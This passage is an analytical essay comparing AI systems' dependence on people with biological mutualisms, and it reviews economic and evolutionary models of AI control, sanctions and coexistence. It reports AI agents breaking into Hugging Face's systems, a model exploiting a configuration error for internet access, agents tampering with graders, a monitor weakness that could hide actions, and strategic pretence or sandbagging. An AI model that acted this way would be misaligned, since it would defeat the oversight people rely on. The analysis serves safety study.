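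Laws might protect people instead, but Mohseni argues that a law constrains an AI only while the AI would lose a lot by breaking it, compared with what it can produce. After that, the law needs another AI to enforce it or a constraint built into the AI itself, so people would depend on the enforcer's alignment. Mohseni gives little attention to the possibility that AIs might enforce property law to protect themselves from one another. Such a law could also protect people, even if no AI cared about them, as long as the AIs did not agree to exclude them.

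The whole argument also depends on *θ* rising and *γ* falling as AI becomes more capable, which Mohseni assumes without deriving. If people keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do without them, *θ* may never pass the limit.

### Rescuing the systems that helped

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people at a loss to themselves. They model lineages of AI systems that share a design and infrastructure, so one failure can affect every copy. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either helps people, which uses a fraction *c* of its resources, or spends everything on its own replication.

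Helping people in general does not give an AI lineage an advantage over other lineages, even if a larger or more capable human population supports more AI. Lineages that contribute nothing share the benefit, just as rhizobia that fix no nitrogen benefit when the whole plant grows. To gain an advantage, a helpful lineage needs some benefit that its competitors do not get.

Such a benefit can arise after a shared failure if people mostly restore the copies that helped them. A helping lineage then grows slightly more slowly in normal cycles but loses less in a failure. Because growth compounds over many cycles, a lineage that is nearly wiped out once can fall far behind a slower one that survives.

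Let *p* be the probability of a shared failure in each cycle, and let *t* be the accuracy with which people target their help, so they restore a helpful copy with probability *t* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *t*. Let *h* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. If people offer only restoration, selection favours helping in a fraction of cases equal to

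*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *t* + *h*)/(2*t* − 1),

or none if this is negative. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the results are:

| Targeting accuracy | Helping favoured if AI cannot restore itself | Self-restoration at which helping disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.06 |
| 85% | 0% | No helping at any level |

In this example, if targeting accuracy falls below about 85.5%, selfish copies get so much restoration that helping brings no net benefit. Even with perfect targeting, helping disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. An AI can therefore lose its incentive to help while people are still by far its best source of recovery.

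Regular rewards work much better than restoration alone. Full helpfulness is favoured if (2*t* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward in normal cycles as a fraction of normal output. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% is enough, whereas restoration alone supports helping in only 8% of cases. Regular rewards are also closer to what legumes do, since legumes supply carbon to productive nodules continuously and not just after a crisis.

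AI lineages can become less dependent on people in two ways. First, they can invest in their own recovery. Selection switches abruptly to this once it protects them more per unit of resources than helping people does. Second, the AI population can grow until a fixed amount of human help is spread over too many copies. If AI can keep growing without help, helpfulness then disappears even though the technology has not changed.

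AI may also be somewhat helpful, but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, selfish activity reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common. They drew 400,000 combinations of parameters, with AI unable to restore itself, and AI was helpful enough in only 2.4% of them. With more favourable ranges for all four main inputs, the figure rose to 99.7%. The results depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts.

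The model includes one protection for people: the human population cannot fall all the way to zero if AI cannot restore itself at all and human capacity to restore it shrinks with the human population. As the human population falls, people repair less AI, so failures reduce the AI population and the harm AI does to people.

### Who pays for accurate targeting?

Somebody who checks how AI systems behave may do the work while everyone benefits from the better systems, unlike a legume, which itself benefits from sanctioning a poor nodule. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited types of people, those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, those who target leave fewer descendants, and targeting disappears. If those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can last, but usually only if enough people already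 do it.

The weakest part of the model is probably its assumption that the temptation to leave evaluation to others plays out through births and deaths over generations. Companies and governments face that temptation too, but they decide how to evaluate AI and can change their policies within months. They can also spread the expense through prices or taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change their results.

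The formula also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently, so some can help while others do not. If all copies act alike, the lineage cannot reduce its risk by mixing the two behaviours. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none, and less self-restoration is enough to eliminate helpfulness.

People may also lose the ability to impose sanctions. In an extension of the model, staying able to manage without AI reduces people's reproduction and helps them only when AI fails. If AI fails in 6% of human generations and the reduction is 30%, selection favours independence in only 20% of cases. Reliable AI can therefore weaken human control, much as choosy hosts can disappear when their partners are good.

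### When penalties favour pretence

As long as people control which AI systems get deployed, they can penalize those that behave badly. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI. A selfish type ignores people's demands, a compliant type helps, a display type only appears to help, and an escape type replicates outside human control.

Suppose helping costs 10% of a system's growth, pretending costs 15% and escaping costs 20%. Evaluators misclassify 10% of the selfish and compliant systems, but never penalize those that pretend or escape. Growth is then as follows, with 1 as the growth of a selfish system that nobody penalizes:

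| Growth removed by a penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty does not outweigh the gain from selfishness. A stronger one harms compliant systems that evaluators misjudge too much, so pretending becomes safer.

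Better evaluation can remove the upper limit. If pretending cost 20% instead of 15%, compliance would do best under any penalty above 12%. If evaluators never penalized compliant systems by mistake, a harsh penalty would not favour pretence either, as long as pretending cost more than helping. So a regulator with poor tests might gain more by improving them than by increasing the penalty. To support the general concern, Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which penalizing misbehaviour visible in AI models' reasoning led the models to hide it.

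Good behaviour may not last after the penalties end. If people treat all systems alike and helping reduces a system's fitness by 5% per cycle, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI cycles. The decline can be slow enough to mislead observers. In three simulations where people still somewhat favoured helpful systems, average helpfulness stayed at 87% or more for the first 50 cycles, although it was heading towards 20–48%.

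### A superintelligence that trades or steals

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts with an AI that is far more capable than people and indifferent to their welfare. It wants zinc that people own, and it can either buy or steal it. Stealing leaves the AI better off than buying if people do nothing, but worse off if they impose a sanction.

The AI therefore needs to know whether people would carry out the sanction. If people would lose 10 by accepting a theft but only 6 by punishing it, they will punish, so the AI trades. If they would lose 14 by punishing it, they will accept the theft, so the AI steals. Mohseni's *γ* measures how much people can hurt an AI, but Thompson adds the condition that punishing must leave people better off than not punishing. Plant sanctions generally meet this condition.

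He then makes the AI too strong for any sanction, but gives people the option of moving to territory controlled by a rival AI. The AI can take a moderate amount each period, which he calls skimming, or take everything at once and drive people away. It prefers to skim if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is the gain from taking everything, *T* the gain from skimming, *s* what it gets per period after people leave and *δ* how much it values the next period relative to this one. If these gains are 10, 6 and 2, it skims when *δ* is at least 0.5. People lose less than under outright theft, much as the risk of losing a client restrains a cleaner fish.

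Thompson then considers a single dominant AI with no rivals. It can still gain by taxing people and leaving them enough to keep producing, because people who lose everything will make less zinc in future. This holds under the same condition as skimming. He expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient, but patience could also lead it to invest in machines that replace people.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance. It pays if it is patient enough, and otherwise it ignores them. Thompson calls this the bleakest case and writes that human welfare worsens at each step. His payoffs do not fit that description, because people get the full benefit of trade with a patient AI in this case, while in the previous one taxation only makes them worse off.

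The worst outcome in this model occurs only if there are no credible sanctions, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But that conclusion assumes the AI wants something that people produce and cannot make it as efficiently itself. The last case also assumes that the AI cannot force people to work. Thompson considers enslavement and argues that a patient AI would keep its slaves healthy and productive, which avoids extinction but which few people would regard as a good outcome.

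### Where the models differ

| Model | What it derives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mohseni | Without alignment, people stay as well off as before only while the AI's dependence and their ability to harm it together exceed the share they need | Dependence declines and human threats become relatively weaker as AI improves |
| Lo and Zhao | Dependence favours helpful AI only if people direct their support accurately enough | Lineages suffer shared failures, and both AI and human behaviour spread through reproductive success |
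| Thompson | A dominant AI leaves people something if they can leave, if it is patient, or if they can withhold future output | The AI continues to want what people produce |

Mohseni and Thompson seem to disagree about whether people can be safe with a dominant AI because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, and Mohseni asks whether they are as well off as before AI. A taxed population avoids catastrophe but is worse off than before. Mohseni's strongest bargainer also behaves much like Thompson's tax collector, leaving people just enough to keep them working.

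Thompson and Mohseni disagree about an AI that needs nothing from people. Thompson suggests that people might pay such an AI to reduce the harm its other activities cause as a side effect. But under Mohseni's definition of full independence, people can add nothing to the AI's output, so it is hard to see what they could pay with.

The effect of competition depends on what the AIs compete for. People can get better terms when AIs compete for human labour or output. But when AIs compete to grow fastest, as in Hendrycks's argument and in the model of shared failures, a system that spends resources on people falls behind unless people specifically reward or protect it. Both kinds of competition could happen at once, but none of the models combines them.

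The models also differ on how severe penalties should be. In Mohseni's, a larger average penalty always works better against misaligned variants, because monitors never penalize aligned ones by mistake and no variant can pretend to be aligned. Lo and Zhao include both possibilities and find that a penalty can be too harsh. Their model is more realistic on this point, since evaluators make mistakes. Their result is also a reason to measure how often well-behaved systems are penalized before increasing penalties.

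## How far does the comparison with dependent AI hold?

People can still withhold almost everything an AI system needs, and developers paused training or delayed models several times in 2026. But the pauses were short or partial, and developers that pause for longer risk falling behind competitors. The biggest difference from plants is in how people detect an uncooperative partner. A legume uses the nitrogen its nodules supply, while people mostly judge AI systems by how they behave in tests. People also have options that plants lack, such as inspecting a system, retraining it or passing laws.

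### What people can withhold

An AI model runs on specialized chips in data centres, which need electricity and regular repairs. Its developer decides whether to train it further and whether to release it, and customers decide whether to use it.

| What people can withhold | Who controls it | What withholding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, the companies that own the chips, and governments that restrict exports | Lost sales, and less computing for other users |
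| Electricity | Grid operators and data-centre owners | Every service in the data centre stops |
| Maintenance | Technicians and their employers | Equipment fails, including equipment that runs other services |
| Deployment | The developer, and regulators where the law allows | Lost revenue, and customers who go to a rival |
| Further training | The developer | Slower research and later releases |
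| Custom | Businesses and individual users | The work of moving to another model, which may be less useful |

Cutting off chips, electricity or maintenance is hard to target at one model, because it affects everything that runs on the same equipment. A yucca has a similar problem when it drops a flower that several moths have laid eggs in. Withholding deployment or training is easier to target, because a developer can stop one model and keep others running. But this works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once somebody has published or stolen them, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

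Customers are like client fish that can visit another cleaning station. When they leave, the developer loses money, but this favours safer AI only if they leave because of unsafe behaviour rather than price or speed. A business that switches from one AI model to another also remains just as dependent on AI.

As with rhizobia, a sanction can work even if the AI doesn't experience it as a punishment, because a model becomes less common when its developer stops copying or training it. Lo and Zhao treat limits on deployment, computing and further training as reductions in the number of copies a system can produce.

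### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

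In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned training run remained on hold after that. OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its threshold for critical cybersecurity capability.

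*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected new models soon but said the pause in training would affect later releases. Investors were already disappointed with the company's growth, and its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some commenters suspected that developers might use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

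OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company tightened security and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

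OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November, it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Withholding one version therefore did not stop the series for long.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that at the end of November the company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended.

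Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following.

These decisions are good evidence that developers will withhold training and release at some loss to themselves, but weaker evidence that they would do so for long. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but it decides when that applies.

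Peas starve a mediocre nodule more readily when they have a better one, whereas a developer is less willing to pause when a rival's model is nearly as good, because customers can use the rival's instead. Anthropic still delayed its next generation of models in the same month that OpenAI released new ones, so the February change did not end voluntary delays.

### Judging AI by tests

A rhizobial strain can't meet a plant's need for nitrogen by only appearing to fix it. People can sometimes check what AI gives them in a similarly direct way. According to Exame, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the help of a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified it. Such a check can show that a proof is correct, but it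 can't show that the model would respect limits in other work.

Safe behaviour is harder to measure because much of it consists of not causing harm, including in situations that have not yet arisen. Evaluators can test only some situations and must infer how the system would behave in the rest. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, many agents tried to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

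Some rhizobia also interfere with their host's control by destroying the plant's peptides. But bacteria acquire such abilities through mutation or new genes, whereas an AI agent may find a weakness in a test while taking it.

Monitoring an AI's work outside formal tests can help but can also fail. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

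How people use test results also affects whether an AI has reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability, because every capable system would then gain by appearing weaker. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold triggers stricter security rather than an automatic halt, but that is still a restriction tied to high capability. A system would have less reason to hide its abilities if restrictions also depended on how well people could monitor and contain it.

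### Copies that share a fault

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it used about 10,000 agents simultaneously on a single mathematical problem. A fault in one copy may appear in all of them, and a test that misses it in one will probably miss it in the others. Removing a widely used model would also interrupt every service that relied on it.

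Shared designs also have an advantage for people, because one repair can fix every copy. A plant has no equivalent, since starving a poor strain in one nodule does not improve the same strain in another.

The timing of shared failures can strongly affect the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated AI that could partly restore itself, while people's ability to restore it grew with the human population. Their 1,000 simulations had identical starting conditions but different sequences of failures. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early failures slowed the spread of AI, which gave the human population time to grow and made human support more valuable. The percentage depends on the chosen inputs, but the result suggests that an early lead for either side could be decisive.

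### Good behaviour while people are in control

Unlike rhizobia, a sufficiently capable AI system might plan for the day when people can no longer penalize it, by behaving well while it depends on them and changing its behaviour later. Natural selection took many generations to produce yucca moths that lay their eggs too late for the plant to respond, but an AI that understood its situation could adopt a similar strategy even if no earlier AI had tried it.

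Selection could produce the same problem without any system changing its mind or waiting for an opportunity. If harsh penalties have favoured systems that only appear to help, as they can in Lo and Zhao's model, the selfish behaviour becomes visible once human control ends.

Mohseni cites an experiment in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. This shows that models can hide an ability when people make them, but not that they would choose to hide one to avoid a future penalty. Good behaviour under supervision is still useful evidence, especially when the tests are varied, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do once people could no longer penalize it.

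Developers therefore also try to train systems to accept human oversight. According to Exame, the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's training prioritises preserving that oversight. The company acknowledges that stating this intention does not guarantee the behaviour, so it still has to test what the model does.

### When people depend on AI

People may also become less able to withhold support because they need what AI provides. A developer that uses a model to write software, run experiments or find security flaws loses that work when it switches the model off. During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown flaws. This made the defences stronger, but the company also relied on AI to decide whether it could safely resume training AI. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, so that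 the two groups do not share reasons to hide misbehaviour.

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still depend on it internally. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models were more capable than earlier ones but harder to control in internal tests. They described debates about keeping future models in-house or stopping the training of more advanced versions. According to Exame's summary of the Axios report, neither company had announced such a decision for the whole next generation. Anthropic said that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate its risks.

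Amodei announced an experiment that addresses one of those risks. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most advanced of its generation) in research on the capabilities of its successors. He suggested that a law could begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay gives people time to find problems before a model helps build the next one, but it does not reduce their dependence on the model afterward.

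People's work has given them leverage. Kulveit and colleagues, whom Mohseni cites, argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. If AI replaced that work, people might have less influence over governments and companies as well as over AI.

### Many people have to act together

A developer that pauses may lose customers to rivals while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk, whereas a legume benefits directly from sanctioning its own nodules.

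Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause is worth 6 to a developer because it reduces the risk of a disaster. The delay sets the developer back 4 if its rivals also pause and 12 if they don't. The developer then gains 2 if everyone pauses but loses 6 if it pauses alone, so it may support a rule for all developers while refusing to pause by itself.

Amodei similarly argued for US federal legislation, saying that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". UA.News reports that he proposed risk assessments before each new training run, before internal use and before release. Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of dangerous ones. Independent experts would also work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

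A few hours after Amodei published his proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Both statements came from companies that would have to follow the rules, and neither is binding. A national law would solve only part of the coordination problem, because developers in other countries could continue.

### What people can do that plants cannot

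People can act before a system causes harm, while a plant can respond only after it has supplied a nodule. Amodei said, for example, that no safety incident had prompted the delay to Anthropic's next generation of models. UA.News also reports that the company had moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal and so protects the company's ability to withhold deployment later.

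People can also inspect an AI system in ways a plant can't inspect its partner. They can read records of the system's actions, let outside experts look for weaknesses and repeat a test under different conditions. If they find a fault, they can retrain the system.

These abilities could make human sanctions more precise than a plant's, because people can correct a useful system instead of choosing between supporting it and cutting it off. But the abilities help only if people use them. The METR and Redwood review found weaknesses before anybody knew of agents exploiting them, which is a good reason to allow such reviews. The reviews would be a better safeguard if the reviewers could also confirm the repairs.

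Laws can bind companies that would not act on their own, and people can change a law when they learn more. People can also use their leverage now to secure terms that will matter later. Mohseni recommends building devices now, while people can still halt AI development, that commit AI to future terms, because terms set later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. But a future system might be able to defeat whatever enforces those terms.

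### The case for optimism

Powerful organisms often coexist with weaker ones whose interests conflict with theirs. In Ethiopia, wolves roam among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. People have little to do with most marine life and rarely try to eliminate even the species that can hurt them, such as jellyfish. Greater capability can make it easier to destroy another group, but it can also make it easier to trade with that group or avoid it.

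This is a fair reason to doubt that a powerful AI would automatically attack people, but a weaker reason to expect people to do well. We can observe only the partnerships that have survived, and many of those depend on each side continuing to supply something. Indifference can also be destructive, as when people clear a forest with no wish to harm the animals in it.

People might also remain useful to an AI that does everything better than they do. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid work could remain for most people because the total amount of AI is limited, so using it for one task means not using it for another. But he notes that if energy can be turned into more computing, depriving people of energy to make more AI could be profitable. Mohseni accepts that people may still add something to production, but replies that their contribution would have to be worth more than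 the resources they need.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI agents some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. Agents that could pursue their goals legally would have less reason to deceive people or try to escape. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose if it broke the law, at least while people could enforce the penalty.

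In the discussion below the essay, Barnett argues that as people lose influence, AI could harm them more easily but would have less reason to. He compares people in that future with today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in the way of anyone else's goals but would be a more likely target if they controlled the world's major governments.

Barnett considers the objection that AI systems might instead treat people like wild animals, which die when others use their land. He thinks people would be safer because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might use technology to increase their own abilities. He also thinks AI systems might adopt norms that protect weaker agents, since each system could later be weaker than a newer one.

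A critic in the discussion replied that AI systems that didn't care about people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. People might bargain to prevent this, but the bargain would amount to extortion, and its terms would worsen as people had less to offer. Barnett answered that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

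His argument is strongest against the fear that an AI would attack people because they might interfere with it, and weaker against the concern that it might want their land or energy. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who cared only about consumption, since satisfying them would take few resources. But people who also want to be able to correct the AI would need it to care enough about them to accept correction.

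### Mutualism under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance" as an alternative to treating AI as a servant that must obey fixed rules. People and AI would develop together under institutions that keep the benefits mutual, make decisions reversible, protect people's psychological safety and have public support.

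The mathematical model has physical, psychological and social layers. In each layer, people and AI can supply what the other needs, conflict reduces the benefits, and governance helps stabilize the relationship. Simulations with suitable governance produced a high level of coexistence and almost no domination by either side. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, lock both sides into a relationship with few benefits, or suppress development.

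This agrees with Lo and Zhao's finding that stronger control is not always better, although the two models reach that result differently. Chakraborty's model shows how governance could help if institutions supplied it. But the model includes governance as a stabilizing influence, so its results are weaker evidence that real institutions would act in time, or keep acting once AI had become profitable or hard to replace.

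### People and AI as one evolutionary unit

Conflict could also decline if people and AI came to reproduce together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) compares this possibility with the origin of complex cells, in which two independent kinds of microbe became one organism.

He illustrates the first step with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Each of 60 small wells held a community that began with equal numbers of both. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains persisted, because each strain's success now depended on the balance between the two.

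A law could do something similar for people and AI by requiring everyone to carry a personal AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. People and devices that worked well together would leave more descendants, so selection could favour devices that helped their owners. The devices would need people from the start, and Rainey expects people to become increasingly dependent on the devices.

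The spread of most current AI resembles horizontal transmission in rhizobia more than the inheritance of mitochondria. A few companies supply the same models to millions of unrelated users, so a model's success depends little on how many children its users have. Companies also replace models within months or years, far too quickly for selection over human generations to correct them.

Even if Rainey's arrangement aligned the interests of people and their devices, it would make it harder for people to leave a bad partner. He warns that a state, or a political or religious group, could interfere with what passes from parent to child and use the devices to influence people's behaviour for its own ends.
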